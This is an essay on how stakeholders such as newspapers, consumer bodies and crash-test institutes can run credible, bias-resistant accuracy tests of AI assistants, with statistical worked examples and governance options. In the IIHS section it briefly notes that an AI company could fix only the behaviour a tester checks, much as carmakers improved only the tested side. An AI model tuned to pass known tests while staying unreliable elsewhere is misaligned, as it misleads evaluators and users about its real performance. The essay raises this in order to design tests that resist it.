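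The court did not find that anyone had rigged the test. Eleven judges dissented when it declined to reconsider its decision. Their opinion in the 9th Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S.* (2003) points out that the original article told readers that the Samurai did well on the standard course and that the testers then made the course harder. The dissenters could not see how such an open account could be malicious, and they warned that a trial would mean "the death of consumer ratings".

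The two sides settled in July 2004, before the case reached a jury and without any payment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. They agreed that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily", which referred to severe turns in certain tests, not routine driving. Consumers Union also promised not to mention the tests in advertising or fundraising. In a similar lawsuit by Isuzu, a jury found some of the organisation's statements false but awarded no damages, The Auto Channel (2002) reported.

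American law gave *Consumer Reports* more room for error than German law gave Warentest, but the magazine still spent eight years in court. Its detailed account of its method helped defend its honesty but could not fix the uneven comparison. The magazine finally had to explain its use of an adverb, which none of its test runs had measured.

### Insurers who test cars

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is the closest parallel to an affected institution that tests AI. Car insurers fund it, and they lose money when the cars it tests protect people badly.

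Insurers, like the public, want fewer injuries, and they lose money when the institute's ratings are wrong. If the institute gave a dangerous car a good rating, more people would buy it and insurers would have to cover the injuries. If it gave a safe car a poor rating, some buyers would choose a less safe one, and insurers would pay for those injuries too. A publisher that rates a chatbot too harshly doesn't lose money in this way.

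The interests of insurers and the public differ where somebody else pays. Suppose a safety feature adds $300 to the price of a car and prevents one death for every 20,000 cars. That is $6 million for each life saved, which is well below the figure of more than $13 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of preventing a death. If the insurer would have paid out $250,000 for that death, it saves

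$250,000 ÷ 20,000 = $12.50 per car,

which is far less than the feature is worth to society. But the insurer doesn't pay the $300 either. If the feature prevented only one death for every 200,000 cars, each life saved would cost $60 million, and the insurer would still gain $1.25 per car. Insurers therefore have too little reason to care about deaths and too little reason to care about what safety costs drivers. They can also raise premiums to cover risks they can predict, which weakens their interest in reducing them.

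Data on driver deaths support the institute's ratings. Its first frontal crash test, introduced in 1995, simulated a collision involving 40% of a car's front. Drivers of cars rated good in that test were 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. The difference was larger for the side-impact test. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash. All the cars in that analysis had side airbags, so the presence of airbags can't explain the difference.

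The institute carried out these studies and has an interest in showing that its ratings work. It adjusted for differences such as the driver's age and the vehicle's weight, but it could not assign people to cars at random, so cars with good ratings may have had more careful owners. However, counting deaths takes much less judgment than deciding whether a chatbot's answer lacks context. Nobody seems to have shown that chatbots with better marks from journalists mislead fewer people.

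The ratings also changed how manufacturers built cars. By 2012 virtually all vehicles earned a good rating in the original frontal test, but people were still dying in frontal crashes, so the institute added a harder test in which only the driver-side quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Drivers of cars with a good rating in this test were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars with a poor rating (IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023)). The effect is smaller than 46% partly because it covers all frontal crashes, many of which don't resemble the test.

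IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only one, a Hyundai Tucson, protected the passenger equally well. Some manufacturers had evidently improved only the side that the institute tested, so in 2017 it began to test both. An AI company could similarly stop its assistant from misquoting the BBC while leaving it just as unreliable with newspapers that don't run tests.

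### How consumer bodies test AI tools

Consumer bodies have begun to test AI products too. In March 2025, Consumer Reports examined six tools that copy a person's voice and found that four had no technical safeguard to make sure the person had consented to the copying.

Which? has run two comparisons of AI assistants. In September 2025, it put 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six tools. It used a British internet address and reset the computer to the same state before each run, so that earlier searches could not affect the answers. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. In 2026, it put 15 questions about personal finance to the free versions of five tools and used slightly different criteria.

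| Tool | Score in 2025 (40 questions) | Score in 2026 (15 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested |

Some of the errors could have cost people money. In the 2025 test, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The limit is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the mistake. When asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees as well as to the free government service. In the 2026 test, ChatGPT invented a savings product and referred people to a pensions service that no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that ended in October 2024.

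These errors are easy to verify, but the overall scores are harder to interpret. Perplexity fell from first place to joint last, which may only reflect the change of questions. If a tool's marks typically vary by 20 points from one question to another, the standard error of its average over 15 questions is

20 ÷ √15 ≈ 5 points.

Asking every tool the same questions reduces that uncertainty, but chance could still account for much of an eight-point gap between first and last.

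Another weakness of the 2025 score for Google's AI Overviews is that they appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, and Which? adjusted the score in proportion. If Google tends to show them for easier questions, the adjustment makes their score too high. For example, if the Overviews and a rival both scored 75% on those 28 questions, and the rival scored 55% on the other 12, the rival would get 69% overall and the Overviews would still get 75%. Which? could have avoided this problem by also comparing all the tools on the same 28 questions.

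Which? also had a stake in the results. It sells financial guidance for £49 a year and advertises this service on the page that reports the 2026 test. One of the test's criteria, ethical responsibility, rewards a chatbot for warning people to consult a professional. Such warnings are sensible when someone asks about a pension, but they also suit an organisation that employs professionals. Perplexity scored 47% on this criterion and 58% on accuracy, so the choice of criteria lowered its overall score.

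Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample and said it had not been able to see the searches or the answers. Google could have challenged particular marks under Warentest's practice of sending measurements to manufacturers. OpenAI said its own tests, with ChatGPT's search feature switched on, had given different results. Which? had warned in 2025 that such features are often off by default. If search was off in its 2026 test, its scores may reflect what most people get from ChatGPT, while OpenAI's results may reflect what they could get by changing a setting.

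## How can an affected institution make its results credible to others?

A publisher that tests an AI assistant can expect complaints like those Google and OpenAI made about the Which? scores, and can also expect to be accused of wanting the assistant to fail. It can't remove its interest in the result, but it can limit its chances to act on that interest and let other people check its work.

Suppose a newspaper wants to know how well one assistant answers questions about the news. It asks 100 questions, each in two wordings on each of two days, which gives 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 answers. The table lists the steps of a protocol for this test.

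| Step | Bias it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register the plan and the headline measure | Picking the most alarming figure afterwards | Planning time, and less freedom to follow up surprises |
| Sample questions from real use | Picking questions the assistant is likely to fail | Collecting the questions |
| Ask with and without the newspaper's name | Faults that the prompt itself causes | Twice as many answers |
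| Repeat each question | One lucky or unlucky answer | Fewer different questions for the same money |
| Hide which system wrote each answer | Favouring one company, or hostility to AI | Editing, and extra answers to mark |
| Have insiders and outsiders mark the same answers | The newspaper's own severity | Twice as much marking |
| Report how far raters agree | A precise figure that hides disagreement | Some answers marked again, and perhaps an embarrassing number |
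| Let the company check facts | The newspaper's own mistakes | A few weeks' delay |
| Release answers and ratings | Showing only the worst examples | Companies learn the questions |
| Disclose licences, lawsuits and lobbying aims | Readers can't allow for interests they don't know about | Critics will quote the disclosure |

### Before the test

The newspaper deposits its plan with a public registry that records the date. The main measure might be the share of answers to ordinary questions that contain an error serious enough to mislead a reader. The plan also has to state how refusals count and what error rate the newspaper would accept. The EBU asks what level of performance is "good enough" but doesn't answer the question. A newspaper that names a figure in advance, such as 5%, can't lower it without anyone noticing when the assistant does well. Registration also makes it harder to leave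 a dull result unpublished, because anybody can see that the newspaper planned a test.

The company could read any questions placed in the registry, so the newspaper should register only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The code can later be used to prove that the questions stayed the same. Goldfarb and colleagues lock their core questions before each run of Forum AI's tests, but they don't publish the questions, so outsiders can't check that they stayed the same.

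The EBU and Which? used search data to choose questions, but people may ask a chatbot different things from what they type into Google. The newspaper could pay a few hundred people to share the news questions they have asked assistants, then draw 100 of those questions at random. It should keep questions on subjects it hasn't covered.

An affected institution's staff will know which of its pages are likely to mislead an AI assistant, such as a satirical column or an old live page. Questions about these pages belong in a separate set with its own score, because adding them to the random sample would raise the headline error rate. The separate set is also the only practical way to study rare faults. If an assistant invents a quote in one answer in 100, a random sample of 200 answers will contain about two invented quotes, which is too few to study.

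### Collecting the answers

Half the answers come from plain questions, and half from the same questions with an instruction to use the newspaper's articles. The broadcasters asked only questions with the instruction. Suppose the assistant names the newspaper without linking to it in 50 of the 200 answers with the instruction, and in two of the 200 without it. The instruction would then be causing nearly all of these errors, and ordinary users would rarely see them. The headline figure should come from the plain questions. The other answers are still useful because they probably contain more of the newspaper's own work to check.

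Repeating the questions catches answers that change from day to day. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Most chatbots were fairly steady, but there were a handful of clear failures, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer. A tester who asked only once could easily have missed that failure or taken it for the model's normal behaviour.

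Repeats do make the overall error rate less precise. If the results of two runs of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the newspaper's 200 plain answers are worth only about

200 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 133

answers to different questions. Two runs are a reasonable compromise for a small test.

Before marking begins, someone outside the panels removes the assistant's name and puts every answer into the same layout, keeping the links. Raters would still know what they were marking if every answer came from one assistant, so the newspaper should mix in some answers from rival products and about 40 written by people in a similar style. After marking, raters can guess where each answer came from. If they are right much more often than chance, the blinding failed and the newspaper should report this.

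### Two panels mark the same answers

The insiders are the newspaper's journalists. The outsiders should mostly come from other occupations, such as librarians and teachers, because freelance journalists may share the insiders' outlook. Both panels get the same criteria and source articles, and raters write down a reason for every serious fault they flag. Suppose they mark the assistant's 400 answers like this:

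| | Outsiders flag a fault | Outsiders flag nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders flag a fault | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| Insiders flag nothing | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Total | 150 | 250 | 400 |

The insiders' rate is 45% and the outsiders' is 37.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Only the 70 disputed answers contribute to it, so its standard error is

√(50 + 20 − (50 − 20)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.021,

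or 2.1 points. The gap is about 3.6 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the panels had marked two different sets of 400 answers, the standard error would have been 3.5 points and the same gap much less convincing. The four answers to each question aren't independent, but even if that doubled the variance, the gap would still be about 2.6 standard errors.

This calculation doesn't account for which raters were chosen. If each panel had only two members, one unusually harsh journalist could produce the whole gap. Using ten raters per panel, with 40 randomly assigned answers each, would make that less likely. Having two raters on each panel mark some of the same answers would show how much colleagues differ.

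The panels disagree on 17.5% of the answers. Across both panels, raters flagged 41.25% of the time, so chance alone would produce disagreement on about 2 × 0.4125 × 0.5875 ≈ 48.5%. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore

1 − 0.175 ÷ 0.485 ≈ 0.64,

slightly below the 0.67 that Forum AI aims for. The newspaper should print this figure beside its headline result.

The gap could mean that the journalists were biased, or that they knew things the outsiders didn't. To find out, a referee whom both panels accept can check the 70 disputed answers against evidence, reading the reasons and sources without knowing which panel flagged each answer. If a journalist says that a quote is invented, the referee can ask for the recording of the interview.

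Suppose the evidence supports 45 of the 50 faults that only insiders flagged and 5 of the 20 that only outsiders flagged. Adding the 130 that both groups flagged gives a corrected total of 180, the same as the insiders' count, so the outsiders had missed real faults. If the evidence instead supports 10 of the insiders' 50 and 15 of the outsiders' 20, the corrected total is 155, or 39%, and the insiders were too severe.

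Some disputes are matters of judgment that no document can settle, such as whether an answer needed more background. Goldfarb and colleagues send such cases to a larger group of experts and finally take a majority vote. That gives every answer a label but hides how the experts split, which is a drawback when the tester has a stake in the result. Reporting a range is more honest. If the referee upholds 30 of the 70 faults, rejects 15 and can't decide 25, the newspaper should report a rate between 40% and 46%.

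The human-written answers help with the undecided cases. If insiders are also about 7.5 points stricter than outsiders on these answers, they probably hold everybody to a higher standard. The comparison will be rough because there are only 40 such answers.

Both panels can also make the same mistake, so the referee should check a random sample of the answers they agreed on. If both panels passed 200 answers and two in a random sample of 40 are seriously wrong, then probably about ten of the 200 are.

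Marking the assistant's answers takes 800 hours at an hour per answer, or £24,000 if raters cost £30 an hour. The newspaper could save £9,000 by having outsiders mark only a random 100 answers. The standard error of the gap would then be about 4.1 points, so a gap of 7.5 points could easily be due to chance.

### Publishing the results

After collecting all the answers, the newspaper sends them to the company with the marks and allows two weeks for corrections. The referee rules on disputed facts, and the newspaper prints the company's reply. The company can't remove a finding or delay publication. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of evaluators who have been given inside access by AI companies. A newspaper that tests a public product doesn't have to accept a company's limits on publication. The company will dispute only the marks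 against it, so its corrections can only lower the error rate. The referee therefore also checks a sample of passed answers for errors the newspaper missed.

The release should include the answers, both panels' marks and reasons, the product's version and settings, and the dates of the test. It should also name the product, because combined results don't help anyone choose between chatbots and let every company assume that the others did worse. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends reporting only combined results on the grounds that the problem affects the whole industry and a "worst offender" would attract too much attention. However, NewsGuard did publish a figure for each chatbot in its election audit.

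A joint study should also release results for each newsroom, so that readers can see which ones graded more strictly. In its announcement of the EBU study, DW reported that its own journalists found notable flaws in 53% of answers and problems with factual accuracy in 29%, both above the study's overall rates.

Forum AI keeps its questions secret so that companies can't tune their products to them, whereas Full Fact prints its questions and model answers in an appendix. The newspaper could combine the two approaches. Forum AI aims to keep 65% of its questions from one round to the next and replace the rest. If the newspaper did the same, it could publish the 35 questions it plans to retire, with their 140 answers, and let outside researchers inspect the other 65 in private.

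The newspaper should also disclose its own interests next to the headline figure. The Reuters Institute observes that publishers have been either signing deals with AI companies or suing them, and occasionally doing both, so readers learn very little from a general statement that the newspaper "has an interest in AI". It should say which companies it is suing, which ones pay it, what laws it is asking for, and which result would help it. CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), which welcomes a new publishers' alliance, sets a good example by disclosing in its first paragraph that its author sits on the board of one founding member's parent company.

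### Who should run the test?

A newspaper could follow every step and still make many small decisions that nobody else sees. It could also hand some or all of the control to others.

| | The publisher runs it | An independent body runs it, with the publisher's questions and raters | A jointly governed body runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to publish | The publisher | The independent body | Publishers, AI companies and others together |
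| Who pays | The publisher | A foundation, a government or a pool of publishers | Members on both sides |
| Does it need AI companies to join? | No | Not for public products | Yes |
| Main weakness | The publisher controls the remaining choices | Somebody has to fund it without controlling it | It may never start |

A publisher can run its own test quickly, which is enough when it wants a correction to a particular answer. The second arrangement is better for producing an error rate that regulators will rely on, and a newspaper can use it without waiting for the AI companies.

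An outside body can make an affected institution's results more persuasive by finding the same faults independently. The charity Full Fact found that chatbots gave many reliable answers, but several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The BBC had reported the same kind of fault in answers about the energy price cap, so Full Fact's finding strengthens the BBC's complaint. Full Fact isn't completely disinterested, since chatbots can reuse its fact checks, and it doesn't have a newspaper's archive. A newspaper could supply some of the raters and questions based on its archive, while Full Fact or a university controlled the scoring and the report.

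If the newspaper also chose and paid the outside body, that body would have a reason to please it, as the factories' auditors had in Gujarat. Several publishers could instead pay into a fund, and somebody else could choose the tester and pay it a fixed fee. A government could also choose the tester. Connecticut set up a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five expert bodies to assess AI systems, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

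Figures from a jointly governed body, like the joint industry committees that measure television audiences, would be the hardest for either side to reject. Publishers have asked for something close to this. In May 2025 the EBU (2025) and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA invited technology companies into a formal dialogue to develop standards of accuracy and transparency. That autumn the EBU said it was talking to the companies on its members' behalf, but no joint test seems to have followed. A company that expected a good score might join, because praise from its critics would be more credible than its own figures. Others would need pressure from a regulator or a licence.

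Publishers and AI companies can't represent everyone's interests. A reader wants a correct answer and may not care who gets the credit, while a freelance reporter may care a great deal. A consumer body such as Which? could represent readers, and journalists' unions could represent freelancers. If each had one seat on a board of ten, the larger members could always outvote them. Requiring at least one of the two to support any change to the definition of a serious fault would give them more influence, though it could sometimes cause deadlock.

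### What SPUR and the EBU could contribute

In February, Tobitt (2026) reported in *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping* that the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News had founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR). It had more than 80 members in over 20 countries in October, according to the Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). Its members provide all its money, and some of them, including the *New York Times*, are suing AI companies.

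SPUR's main product is a standard for reporting how AI systems use articles, and it released the first full version on 2 October. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* explains the five events that a company would report to the publisher: its system retrieving an article, basing an answer on it, citing it, or displaying part of it, and a user engaging with the answer. If an assistant based 1,000 answers on a newspaper's articles and cited the newspaper in 300, the records would show that 70% of the answers didn't credit it. They wouldn't show whether any of the answers was accurate, and SPUR doesn't test assistants.

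The records would come from the AI companies, so publishers would need a way to check them. The newspaper could compare them with its saved answers. If 120 of the 400 answers cite the newspaper but the company's records for the same questions show only 90 citations, a quarter of the citations are missing from the records. SPUR planned a technical committee meeting on this problem for 15 October, according to *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

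Abu-Fadel also reports that the standard is voluntary and that no AI company was known to have committed to it. SPUR had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, and none had confirmed by early October. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun introducing their own forms of usage reporting. Publishers can apply pressure through licences, which can require a company to report under SPUR's rules. A licence could also require the company to cooperate with an accuracy test.

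SPUR would be a poor choice to run that test. Publishers created it to gain control over their work and get better terms for it, and Digiday describes public criticism of companies that use content without permission as the "stick" in its strategy. A bad accuracy score would give SPUR another way to apply pressure. Its members could more usefully give questions, archives and money to an outside body. The BBC, as a founder, should also disclose its membership in any future test it runs.

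SPUR's members include small publishers. *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026) lists the local site Blog Preston among the October recruits, and the Independent Media Association is also a member. But SPUR offers membership only to news organisations and trade bodies, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A freelancer could take part only through an association, and readers have no equivalent route.

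The EBU is better prepared to run regular tests. It has 113 members in 56 countries, and it already has rating criteria, training materials and a guide to errors. But the rolling monitoring it hoped for doesn't seem to have started by early December 2026. A smaller and steadier test might be easier to sustain. If each of the 22 broadcasters marked ten answers a month, they would mark 220 together and 2,640 in a year, nearly as many as in the 2025 study. With an error rate of around 45%, the standard error of the difference between two quarters would be

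√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 660) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 points, so a change of six points from one quarter to the next would probably be real. Each broadcaster would need about ten hours a month.

The EBU (2025) itself calls "ongoing independent monitoring" essential, and its members can't provide that alone while they campaign for new rules. They could keep supplying the questions and half the raters, and let an outside body recruit the second panel, choose the headline figure and publish the results.
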